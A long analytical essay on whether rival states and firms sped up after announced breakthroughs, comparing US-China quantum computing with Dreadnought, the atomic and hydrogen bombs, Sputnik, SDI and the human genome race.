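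The order for agencies to migrate to post-quantum cryptography is a different kind of response because it threatens nobody and applies whichever country builds a codebreaking computer. A rival that learns of it has a reason to read what it can before the agencies finish migrating, but no new reason to fear an attack.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was much more explicit. In a November 2025 report about competition with China, it recommended a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with cryptography among the three priority uses. But the Commission's job is to monitor China, so its report would have discussed Chinese progress even without a recent breakthrough.

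Krause sees the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which provided $1.2 billion, as a first American response to Chinese ambitions. Two years earlier, China had launched Micius, a satellite for quantum communication. Quantum communication uses qubits to exchange encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping, so it can protect a state's secrets but cannot break another state's codes. If Krause is right, Chinese progress in quantum communication helped to justify American spending on quantum computing.

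European governments have been the most direct about spending to keep up with the United States and China. Germany's 2023 programme of more than $3.3 billion explicitly aimed to catch up with both countries, according to Messmer, Shires and van Rij's *Quantum technology competition must not become an arms race* (2023). B.T.'s *EU planlægger milliardfond til kunstig intelligens og kvanteteknologi* (2026) quotes an EU official on the European Commission's November 2026 proposal for a Quantum Act and a €50 billion technology fund. The official described a global race in which the United States and China are increasing their investment, and concluded that it is time for Europe to act. This shows that American and Chinese spending helped Commission officials argue for the plan, but not that they would have proposed less without it.

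China's plans put more emphasis on economic growth. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 make quantum technology a new source of growth, alongside fields such as nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. That passage mentions no rival. In July 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published *全球量子计算研究进入关键跨越期* ("Global quantum computing research enters a critical period of transition"; 张 and 沈, 2026). The article lists Trump's order among several countries' efforts, and criticises both attempts to wall off the technology and exaggerated claims about it.

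The Xinhua article also quotes two leading physicists at the University of Science and Technology of China. Lu Chaoyang said the peak was lower than people had thought and researchers were climbing faster. This fits the falling estimates for breaking RSA, and is a reason to speed up even without a rival. Zhu Xiaobo said his team was preparing for large-scale engineering and that Chinese researchers supported an open, shared system of knowledge.

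The researchers and officials interviewed for the Belfer Center seldom mentioned national security as a goal, though they may have been careful because they were talking to an American visitor with a military background. The interviewer suspected that they would be less keen on cooperation if they thought China was ahead. Lu also doubted the widely quoted figure of $15 billion for Chinese government spending, which Messmer and colleagues cite, and thought the real amount might be a third of that. If so, a government that bases its budget on the larger figure is overestimating Chinese spending by about $10 billion.

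### How far apart are the United States and China?

Google and the University of Science and Technology of China have published similar hardware results several times, so some of the lags between them can be measured. The dates below are journal publication dates.

| Milestone | Google | Chinese team | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim to beat classical computers at any task | October 2019 | December 2020 | 13 months |
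| The same claim with superconducting qubits | October 2019 | October 2021 | 24 months |
| A 105-qubit superconducting processor | December 2024 | March 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Error correction that improves as qubits are added | December 2024 | December 2025 | 12 months |

The first lag is between two different kinds of machine. Google's used 53 superconducting qubits, while China's Jiuzhang sent light through a network of mirrors and beam splitters. Each performed a sampling task that suited its own hardware and had no practical use. The threshold was also open to dispute. Google said its task would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough.

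The 12-week lag is even less informative. Google announced its Willow processor on 9 December 2024, and the Chinese team posted its first paper on Zuchongzhi 3.0 about a week later. The team must have designed, built and tested its 105-qubit processor before the announcement, because nobody can do that in a week. At most, Google's news affected when the team published. Both processors had 105 qubits, but only Google had shown that adding physical qubits made a logical qubit more reliable, which matters far more for codebreaking than the qubit count. The Chinese team published the same result a year later, using a later version of its processor.

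These lags of up to two years are shorter than the three to five years that the Belfer Center's interviewees estimated. Part of the difference arises because the table omits American results that no Chinese team has matched, since their lag can't yet be measured. The interviewees may also have been thinking of suppliers, software and private investment, which matter more for building a machine with a hundred thousand qubits than for a laboratory demonstration. The dates cover only publicly known work, and codebreaking is the use that a government has most reason to pursue in secret.

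If the United States built a codebreaking computer in 2035, China would have one by 2037 with the one- or two-year lag seen in the laboratory, or in 2040 with a five-year lag. The three extra years of exclusive access could be valuable to an intelligence agency, but only if Chinese organisations were still sending secrets with RSA or elliptic-curve encryption during those years.

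## Did announced weapons breakthroughs make rival states speed up?

The lags between Google and its Chinese counterparts show how close the two sides are, but not whether either sped up because of the other. Older weapons races offer better evidence, since historians can now compare what a government knew with what it did next. The British battleship Dreadnought, the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the Sputnik satellite and the American missile-defence plan of 1983 all became public on known dates. In every case the rival already had some kind of programme. The cases differ on the other two parts of the test, which are whether a dated decision followed the news and cited it, and whether a milestone shifted from an earlier schedule.

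### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

Britain began building HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and had the ship on trials a year later. It carried ten 12-inch guns, whereas earlier battleships carried a few very large guns and many medium ones, and its turbines made it about three knots faster. Between 1899 and 1905 Britain had completed 27 battleships and Germany 14, according to Hansard's *Battleships British and German*, part of the official record of Parliament. The new ship made all 41 look second-rate, which hurt Britain more than Germany because Britain had more of them. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Battleship Design* notes that contemporaries and later historians criticised Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, for giving up Britain's lead.

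Germany had committed itself to a large fleet well before this. By November 1904 it had sanctioned two new battleships a year up to 1909, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1905). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted more, and according to the historian Lambi he had announced as early as 1901 or 1902 that he intended to propose a new navy law. In February 1905, eight months before work on Dreadnought began, his office decided to ask for six more large cruisers, which would help keep the building rate at three large ships a year.

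The two countries' budgets provided for these numbers of battleships and large cruisers:

| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 3 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

For two years after Dreadnought appeared, then, Germany ordered no more ships than before, and Britain ordered fewer. In 1905 the Admiralty had said that it needed four large ships a year, or 16 in the four budgets from 1906–07 on. By July 1909, according to Hansard (1909), Britain had provided for 12 in that period and Germany for 14. (The count left out four of the eight British ships of 1909–10, which were still conditional.)

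The news at first delayed Germany. German designers had started work in 1903 on the ships that became the Nassau class, and had moved towards an all-big-gun design before Britain built Dreadnought. Construction should have begun in 1906, but the builders did not lay down Nassau until 22 July 1907, a date that a member of Parliament cited in Hansard's *Naval Programmes* (1908). In *Secret History*, a 1907 letter to King Edward VII, Fisher boasted that Dreadnought had "paralysed" Germany for 18 months, because larger ships meant spending £12.5 million on widening the Kiel Canal and dredging harbours. That sum would have paid for nearly seven Dreadnoughts. Fisher was not neutral, since he was defending his own ship, but History of War's *Nassau class battleships* also attributes the gap in German building to Dreadnought. Nassau entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Dreadnought.

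The news therefore affected the type and price of German ships more than their number. Lambi found that matching British ship types cost more than the rest of the 1906 programme, and that Tirpitz expected it to damage relations with Britain. The number rose only in 1908. According to Hansard (1911), a new law cut the replacement age for German battleships from 25 years to 20, which raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four until 1911. Dreadnought had made old battleships less worth keeping, which may have contributed to this decision, but two years had passed and Tirpitz had wanted more ships all along.

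Britain's response to the 1908 law is much easier to identify. The government suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster than the law allowed, so it ordered eight large ships in a single year. Naval spending rose 29%, from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to £40.42 million in 1910–11, according to figures in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. The clearest acceleration of the race therefore came from the country that had made the breakthrough, in response to its rival's building rate. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* dates the open race to these events of 1908 and 1909, and argues that British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906.

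Dreadnought still helped Germany narrow the gap. Britain completed 3.5 times as much armoured tonnage as Germany from 1901 to 1906, but only 1.5 times as much from 1907 to the end of 1912, based on the totals in Hansard (1912). Britain kept its lead because it could outspend Germany. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 ships of the new type built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

Historians disagree about why Britain built Dreadnought, and Ross reviews the dispute in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*. Arthur Marder, whose account dominated for decades, thought Fisher was preparing for war with Germany. Later historians pointed to a budget crisis, the French cruisers that threatened British trade, and Fisher's belief that submarines would soon make battleships useless near a coast. Ross thinks Fisher wanted the ship mainly to prove technologies for a fast, lightly armoured cruiser, and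 lost control of what followed.

John Brooks, another of the historians Ross discusses, calls Dreadnought a mistake. The Admiralty's traditional policy was to let others innovate and then outbuild them, and Brooks thinks keeping to it would have delayed the race without weakening British security. His argument depends on how long other countries would have taken to build a similar ship. An Italian designer published a plan for an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and the US Congress authorised two such ships in March 1905, before Britain laid down Dreadnought. Britain could probably have postponed the change by a few years at most.

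### The atomic bomb, 1945

The Soviet Union restarted its uranium research in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov ran a new laboratory for it from 1943. Spies kept Moscow well informed about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, but this knowledge did not lead to a large effort. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 staff, 25 of them scientists. That September he complained to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, that the work was getting little support.

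The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August, Stalin put Beria in charge of a Special Committee with authority over the whole Soviet nuclear project and priority access to labour and materials. The Soviet science budget roughly tripled in 1946. By 1950 the CIA estimated that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining.

No other case shows such a large and prompt reaction. The evidence that Stalin acted because of Hiroshima is partly later testimony, including a report that he told Kurchatov the bombing had destroyed the balance of power. The end of the war with Germany in May is another possible cause, because it freed people and factories for new work. But victory in Europe had not led to a crash programme in May, June or July. Stalin had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but the world did not see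 one work until August.

The news's effect on the date of the first Soviet test is much harder to estimate, because Kurchatov's small laboratory had, before Hiroshima, no realistic schedule for building a bomb. The government set the first firm deadline in June 1946, demanding a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. The test took place almost 20 months late, on 29 August 1949, but the delay does not rule out a large speedup.

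Espionage also brought forward the date of the first Soviet bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the leadership wanted the one that had already worked, and the Soviet design was not tested until 1951. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that espionage saved roughly two or three years.

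A copied design was useless without plutonium, and making plutonium took uranium that the Soviet Union did not have. Soviet teams searching occupied Germany in 1945 found about 100 tons of uranium, which Kurchatov later said had saved a year. Even so, the first production reactor started only in June 1948, and the bomb had to wait for its output. Spies also reported how the Americans built reactors and separated plutonium, but the Soviets still had to mine the ore and build the plants. This was the work that Stalin's decision of August 1945 could speed up.

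The American government also helped the Soviet project by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report left out the design of the bomb but described the main methods of producing uranium and plutonium, including which ones had worked. A Russian edition of 30,000 copies appeared early in 1946. Beria allowed only Kurchatov and a few others to read the spies' reports, but any engineer in the project could read Smyth's. Nobody has convincingly estimated how much time this saved. It probably helped most in coordinating thousands of people who could not be told where their instructions came from.

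The hurry made the Soviet program less safe. From 1949 the Soviet plutonium works poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villages downstream used for drinking water. Plant workers received large doses of radiation as managers pushed to meet production targets. Some of this would have happened even at a slower pace, because Soviet industry seldom put safety first in the 1940s, but Beria's deadlines left managers no time to build proper storage.

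### The hydrogen bomb, 1950

Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test, and American officials began to argue about how to respond. Some wanted a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. American physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without finding a design that worked. A committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme, but Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

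The Soviet government ordered the development of its own hydrogen bomb on 26 February, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing resembles the Soviet response to Hiroshima, and the announcement may have hastened the order, but it cannot have started the research. The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm had been leading a group on the subject since 1948. By the end of that year one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, had proposed the "layer cake", a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and the February order adopted this design.

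The tests that followed give different lags depending on the threshold:

| Date | Country | What it tested | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | First two-stage bomb, far too heavy for an aircraft | 10.4 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer cake, small enough for an aircraft | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Two-stage bomb with solid fuel | 15 megatons |
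| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

In a two-stage bomb, an atomic explosion compresses a separate package of fusion fuel, and the bomb can be made almost arbitrarily powerful. The layer cake had one stage and could not be made much more powerful. The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States if any bomb that burns fusion fuel counts as a hydrogen bomb, but three years behind if only a two-stage bomb counts.

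The February order called for a layer-cake bomb in 1954, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953. Since that schedule was set after Truman's announcement, it isn't evidence of how much time the announcement saved. Truman's decision brought more staff and computing time to Los Alamos, but the American delay had little to do with money. The early designs kept failing on paper until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of the two-stage arrangement in early 1951.

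Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would have pursued the hydrogen bomb even if Truman had held back. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Holloway's reading of the Soviet evidence supports him. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American programme, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could still have waited. The Soviet "layer cake" bomb was much weaker than the one the Americans tested in 1952, and York calculated that the Americans could have begun in earnest after seeing it without falling dangerously behind. His argument would hold even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, because it relies on American speed rather than Soviet restraint.

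A successful test may have had more influence than the speech. Soviet physicists turned seriously to two-stage designs in the spring of 1954, soon after the 15-megaton American explosion in March. Their own calculations were also showing that the layer cake had no future, but the American test proved that some better design existed.

### Sputnik, 1957

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, the United States was already trying to launch one. The White House had announced its plan in July 1955, as a contribution to an international research programme that would run until the end of 1958. The Navy was building a new rocket, Vanguard, to launch the satellite. The Army's older rocket, Jupiter-C, had reached nearly 1,100 kilometres in September 1956, but the Pentagon had refused to let the Army try to put a satellite in orbit with it. The Air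 Force was developing the Atlas intercontinental missile and a reconnaissance satellite.

Sputnik is a rare case in which the effect of an announcement can be measured. On 8 November 1957, five days after the Soviet Union launched a second and much heavier Sputnik, the Pentagon told the Army to prepare a launch. The Army put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit 84 days later, on 31 January 1958. Vanguard, a separate American project, first succeeded on 17 March. If Vanguard would have flown on the same date anyway, the Army's launch put an American satellite in orbit 45 days sooner. Even this small gain was possible only because the Army's rocket already existed.

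Sputnik sped up another weapon, the submarine-launched missile Polaris, by much more. The Navy had planned to put Polaris into service in 1963, but the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960, more than two years early. This was partly because the Navy offered, after Sputnik, to accept a first version with a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500. The program's managers had wanted to go faster even before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, and they got the money to do so because of it.

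Congress and the White House also created several institutions within a year:

- The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958 to run research that belonged to no single service.
- Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.
- NASA, the civilian space agency, opened on 1 October.

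The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, more than tripled to $134 million in 1959. In this case, the officials who made the decisions constantly cited the news of Sputnik. But the changes were less new than they looked. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees, and members of Congress had already been drafting bills on aid to students, though there were enough votes to pass them only after Sputnik.

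Much of this money went to work unrelated to the satellite race. The Advanced Research Projects Agency soon lost most of its space work to NASA and the armed services, and in the 1960s it funded the computer network that grew into the Internet. That makes the agency one of the most productive responses to a rival's success, though nobody planned that result.

Historians differ on how deep the reaction went. Walter McDougall, in *…the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), treats Sputnik as the moment when the American government took charge of technological change. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), describes how President Eisenhower thought the alarm exaggerated and resisted most demands for spending. Eisenhower had some reason for calm. Four days after the launch, a Pentagon official told him that the Soviet Union had helped the United States by establishing that satellites could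 fly over other countries, because America wanted to launch spy satellites. Fear of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist still kept him under pressure.

Haste also led to a public failure. Vanguard's engineers had planned the launch of 6 December 1957 as the first test with all three stages working. But the White House had announced in October that the rocket would carry a satellite, so reporters from around the world watched it rise about a metre and explode.

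### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983

President Reagan announced on 23 March 1983 that the United States would develop defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. The programme, called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), differed from the other breakthroughs because nothing had yet been built or tested. Some admirers later said it had won the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a competition its economy could not sustain.

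In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tested this claim against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. Soviet planners hardly took SDI into account in 1983 and 1984. The government made its main decision on 15 July 1985, almost 28 months after Reagan's speech, when it approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. The programmes were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it, without a commitment to deploy a system.

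Most of the projects in these programmes were older than SDI. The government had first approved the new missile defences around Moscow in 1978, and Skif, a space-based laser weapon, dated from 1976. The defence industry grouped these projects under new headings, along with nearly every satellite and launcher then in development, apparently to secure its funding. Most of the projects never got beyond paper studies. Podvig concluded that the response was unlikely to have measurably strained the Soviet economy.

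The decisions of July 1985 did bring one milestone forward. Engineers had expected to fly a Skif demonstration craft by the end of 1987 and were now required to fly one in 1986, which they could do only by building a mock-up with little working equipment. The mock-up flew in May 1987, so by date alone the milestone was accelerated by several months. But the government had cancelled most of its experiments for fear of upsetting arms-control talks, and a software error kept it from reaching orbit. All work on the project had stopped by September.

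Soviet experts had good reasons not to hurry. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Getting past a defence was also much cheaper than building one. Engineers studied missiles that burned out sooner, missiles that spun so that a laser could not heat one spot, and a large missile that would split into as many as eight parts early in its flight. In July 1987 the leadership received detailed plans for such countermeasures, most of which used proven technology. The plans were never carried out, but Podvig thinks that having them gave the leadership the confidence to negotiate cuts in its own missiles.

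Kataev's papers also record a much faster reaction to a different American weapon. On 13 November 1984, the United States carried out the second test of a rocket that a fighter aircraft could fire at satellites. Two weeks later, the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a system of the same kind. Officials must have begun preparing the decision earlier, perhaps after the first test in January. Even so, the government moved faster to copy this weapon, which was already flying, than it did in the same two years to respond to one that existed only as a plan.

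Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, starts from the opposite impression, that Soviet leaders reacted very strongly to SDI. They raised it at every opportunity and for years refused to make agreements on other weapons unless SDI was limited too. Westwick attributes this to their fear that lasers in space could strike targets on the ground without warning, a danger Gorbachev described in a June 1985 letter to Reagan. He quotes the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev: "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Westwick is mainly describing diplomacy and Podvig is describing budgets and schedules. But they differ on how long the interest lasted. Podvig found no sign that work on the programme's beam weapons continued after 1987, while Westwick cites a Soviet X-ray laser test late that year as evidence that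 the preoccupation persisted.

Spending figures fit Podvig's conclusion. Arms Control Wonk (2004), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes a historian's summary of CIA estimates that Soviet military spending grew by 1.3% a year for a decade from 1975, then by 4.3% a year from 1985 to 1987. The CIA attributed the faster growth to earlier decisions rather than to SDI, and purchases of offensive strategic weapons grew by only 1.4% a year. The American military budget was growing by about 8%.

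SDI may still have influenced the end of the Cold War. It could have changed what Soviet leaders believed about their country's technology without changing what they spent, and Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he always felt it had played some part. But as far as one official's archive can show, the Soviet Union did not exhaust itself trying to keep up.

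### How the two superpowers innovated

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista offers an explanation of why reactions differed so much. He compared how the United States and the Soviet Union developed new weapons, with battlefield nuclear weapons as the main case. In the United States, new weapons usually began with scientists and officers who saw a technical possibility and then looked for support. They cited a foreign threat late in the process, to justify a project that already had backers. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged such initiatives. Research continued on a small scale until the leadership noticed a development abroad. The leadership could then move people and factories on a scale that no American agency could match.

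The Soviet atomic bomb fits this pattern almost exactly, since a neglected laboratory grew into an industry after August 1945. On the American side, Polaris and the education act fit too. Other cases fit less well. Tamm's group had a hydrogen bomb design before Truman gave the Soviet leadership anything to respond to, although Fuchs's reports of American work had helped prompt the research. In the 1980s, Soviet weapons designers used SDI to promote their old projects, much as American designers had used Sputnik.

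If Evangelista is broadly right, a Soviet decision that followed an American success is reasonably good evidence of a reaction, because little would have happened in the Soviet system without the leadership. An American decision that cited a Soviet success is weaker evidence, though the citation still mattered if it led Congress to provide funding sooner, as it did for Polaris.

### How long followers took

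Nick Bostrom, who had co-written *Racing to the Precipice*, collected dates for several strategic technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). For the two superpowers they are:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 year |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1 year |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | Under a year |
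| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 5 years |

The second country was never more than about five years behind, but others took longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 and China 19. Bostrom used the dates to ask whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. If rivals are typically months or a few years apart, the answer depends on whether the decisive stage of AI development takes less time than that gap.

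Several of these lags depend on the choice of milestone. The hydrogen bomb lag counts the layer cake as a hydrogen bomb, and would be three years otherwise. The missile dates are when the weapons were ready for use. If we used the first successful long-range flight, the Soviet Union would come first instead, because it flew its missile in August 1957 and the United States did not fly Atlas over its full range until November 1958.

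The first American human spaceflight was not a reaction to the first Soviet one. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and Alan Shepard made a shorter flight into space 23 days later, in a capsule that NASA had been preparing since 1958. After a chimpanzee's flight in January went faster and higher than planned, NASA's rocket engineers insisted on one more test without a passenger, which they flew on 24 March. If Shepard had been on that flight, he would have reached space 19 days before Gagarin.

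## Did rivals' advances speed up civilian technology races?

Weapons programmes are secret, and governments spend heavily on them. Civilian rivals publish more and often buy their equipment from the same suppliers, so it is easier to see why their schedules changed. In the race to sequence the human genome, both sides used the same new model of sequencing machine, so it is a good test of how an enabling technology affects a race. Economists have also looked for evidence of racing in thousands of smaller projects in drug research, disk drives and biology.

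### One machine for both sides

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, called bases. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish reading it in 2005. Its main backers were two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. A sequencing machine reads only a few hundred bases at a time, so laboratories break DNA into fragments, read them, and use the overlaps to put the fragments in order.

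Nearly all the project's laboratories used sequencers from ABI, a subsidiary of Perkin-Elmer. By 1998 ABI had a prototype of a new model, the 3700. Older machines ran samples through slabs of gel, while the 3700 drew each sample through its own gel-filled capillary tube, so it could load samples automatically. It handled 96 samples at once and worked several times faster than its predecessor. Sulston (2002) points out in *The Common Thread* that the public laboratories' purchases had helped to drive the 3700's development. Sulston ran the Sanger Centre, the main British laboratory, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

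Perkin-Elmer began to compete with its own customers in May 1998, when it committed at least $300 million to a new company, later named Celera, led by the biologist Craig Venter. The public laboratories learned of the plan on 8 May. Celera planned to use 230 of the new machines to read 100 million bases a day, and promised a "substantially complete" genome in 2001. In May 1998 the public project had sequenced 13% of the genome, including the 3% that was finished.

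At 100 million bases a day, Celera could read three billion bases, the length of the human genome, in 30 days. But it read random fragments, which overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Fragments that cover the genome *c* times over on average miss about *e*⁻ᶜ of it, or 37% at onefold coverage, 5% at threefold and 0.25% at sixfold. Sixfold coverage would take Celera 180 days. With enough machines, a rival could therefore make up most of an eight-year head start in reading DNA. According to BioCentury's *Celera crosses finish line* (2000), Celera started on the human genome in September 1999 and announced on 6 April 2000 that it had sequenced one person's DNA, though it had yet to assemble the pieces.

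Assembly was the weak point of Celera's plan. The company meant to break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. About half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, so a fragment may seem to fit in many places. The public laboratories avoided much of this problem by first working out where larger pieces belonged and then sequencing them one by one.

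### How the public schedule changed

The Human Genome Project revised its dates twice in the ten months after the news about Celera:

| Schedule | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 1998 | None planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |

The draft was to cover at least 90% of the genome. The Human Genome Project was already under way when news of the private venture came out, and it then made decisions, with known dates, that moved a milestone ahead of the earlier schedule. Its leaders insisted in public that they were not racing, but The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described the first revision as their response to the private venture.

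The fastest decision is weaker evidence than it looks. On 13 May, five days after the news, the Wellcome Trust doubled the Sanger Centre's funding so that it could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. Sulston's team had prepared the request long before it had heard of Celera, and he added only one handwritten line about the company to his notes. The Trust's Michael Morgan at first feared that the news would lead the governors to reject the request, since they might see no point in paying for work a company was about to do. Sulston told them they now had to pay to keep the genome freely available. The news did not prompt the request, though it may have made the governors keener to approve it.

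Celera's arrival affected work on other species differently. Sulston and his American partners had almost finished the genome of a small worm, so they carried on. Gerald Rubin's team had sequenced 20 million of the fruit fly's 120 million bases. When Venter offered to sequence the rest jointly, Rubin accepted at once because he saw that he could not compete. His decision fits patent-race theory, which predicts that a follower with no chance of winning will drop out, though Rubin also insisted that the data be public and was glad to return to other research.

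### Machine or rivalry?

The new sequencer would have helped the public project even if Celera had never existed, because the laboratories intended to buy it anyway. In the Sanger Institute's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000), Eric Lander, who ran one of the largest American laboratories, attributed the acceleration to automation, computing and better organisation. The laboratories' costs were also falling. Sulston puts them at 50 cents per finished base in May 1998, though the best laboratories were already cheaper. NHGRI, the NIH institute in charge of the project, put the average at 20 to 30 cents by March 1999.

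The first revision owed more to the rivalry. In September 1998 Celera was still waiting for its 3700s to arrive, so nobody had yet used the machine on a large scale. Robert Waterston, who led a laboratory in St. Louis, had proposed a draft more than three years earlier. He wanted to produce a fast version with 99.9% accuracy and perfect it later, but the project kept sequencing and finishing at the same pace until Celera appeared.

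The second revision is harder to explain. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reported that the leaders credited an efficient pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race. The draft moved forward by more than a year and a half, but the date for the finished sequence stayed at 2003. Rivalry could explain this, since Celera was competing only to produce a draft. The machine could also explain it, since it sped up reading but did little for finishing, the largely manual work of closing gaps and correcting errors. Sulston estimates that finishing made up at least half the cost. If it also took half the time, then by Amdahl's law even instant reading would only have doubled the overall speed.

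The public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003, two years ahead of the original target. It is unknown how much of that time the rivalry saved, because the machine and falling costs would have saved some of it anyway. The original target may also have been too early. In *Prepared Statement*, his testimony to Congress, Venter said that even scientists in the project had worried that 2005 was optimistic. The draft had no original target date for comparison. Most likely, the machine made an early draft affordable and the rivalry led the public project to produce one.

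Venter denied that there was a race. He argued that if there had been one, his parent company would not have supplied its machines "in massive amounts to the public program", as Pihl-Carey reported in BioWorld. This is a poor argument, because a manufacturer that sells to both sides earns more when both hurry. Perkin-Elmer had created Venter's company, and it profited from selling machines to the public laboratories as they responded to that company.

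### What the hurry cost

The working draft needed to be only 99% accurate, compared with 99.99% for the finished sequence. Across 90% of the genome, that allowed up to 27 million errors instead of 270,000. At a meeting in late May 1998, the public project's leaders leaned towards covering the genome about three times over before finishing it, rather than the usual six. By the formula above, random fragments would miss about 5% of the bases at that coverage, and they would miss more in practice because some stretches of DNA are hard to copy in the laboratory.

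On 26 June 2000 the two sides jointly announced that they had completed their drafts, and President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, celebrated with them by video link. Months later, The NIH Catalyst (2000) still gave "by years end" as the expected date for the complete public draft. The tie was a political settlement, so the date of the announcement is weak evidence of who was ahead.

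Celera also used the public project's data, which the laboratories released every day, and said this had saved it time and about $60 million. Some of Celera's speed therefore came from its rival's open data rather than from the machine. Lander said that Celera's method had failed, while the company maintained that it would have worked, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. Maynard Olson, a geneticist in the public project, told Congress in 1998 to expect 100,000 serious gaps in Celera's sequence, and Sulston writes that he was right.

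The race also nearly split the public project. In the autumn of 1998 Lander wanted laboratories to sequence pieces of DNA chosen at random, because his own had too few mapped pieces to work at full speed. Sulston thought this would ruin the division of labour between countries. He accused Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, of being about to destroy the international programme, something Venter had failed to do. They settled the dispute in December, when Sulston and Waterston offered to supply other laboratories with mapped pieces.

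The loss of quality was mostly temporary, because the public laboratories later built on the draft and finished the sequence. Much of the hurried work therefore remained useful. Other kinds of research offer less chance to repair such work.

### Drug companies and disk-drive makers

*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) looked for racing in drug discovery, a textbook example of a patent race. Ten large companies, five American and five European, supplied confidential figures for individual research programmes over 20 years. Together the companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. If they were racing, a company should have spent more when its rivals did, and each rival's success should have left that company less to discover.

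Drug companies' research spending depended little on what their rivals spent. In a later talk, printed in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), Iain Cockburn said that a programme's spending depended almost entirely on what the company had spent on it the year before. Rivals' spending made no difference once he and Henderson had allowed for scientific news that affected everyone, such as the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year, though their original article describes the correlation as weak rather than absent. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, was about 2% more productive. Companies seem to have gained more by learning from rivals' discoveries than they lost when rivals made those discoveries first.

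The companies may still have reacted to each other despite these results. As Cockburn pointed out, a follower that sees a rival too far ahead may give up, which would weaken any correlation in spending. The study also covered only discovery, and companies might behave differently in later stages, when they test drugs on patients.

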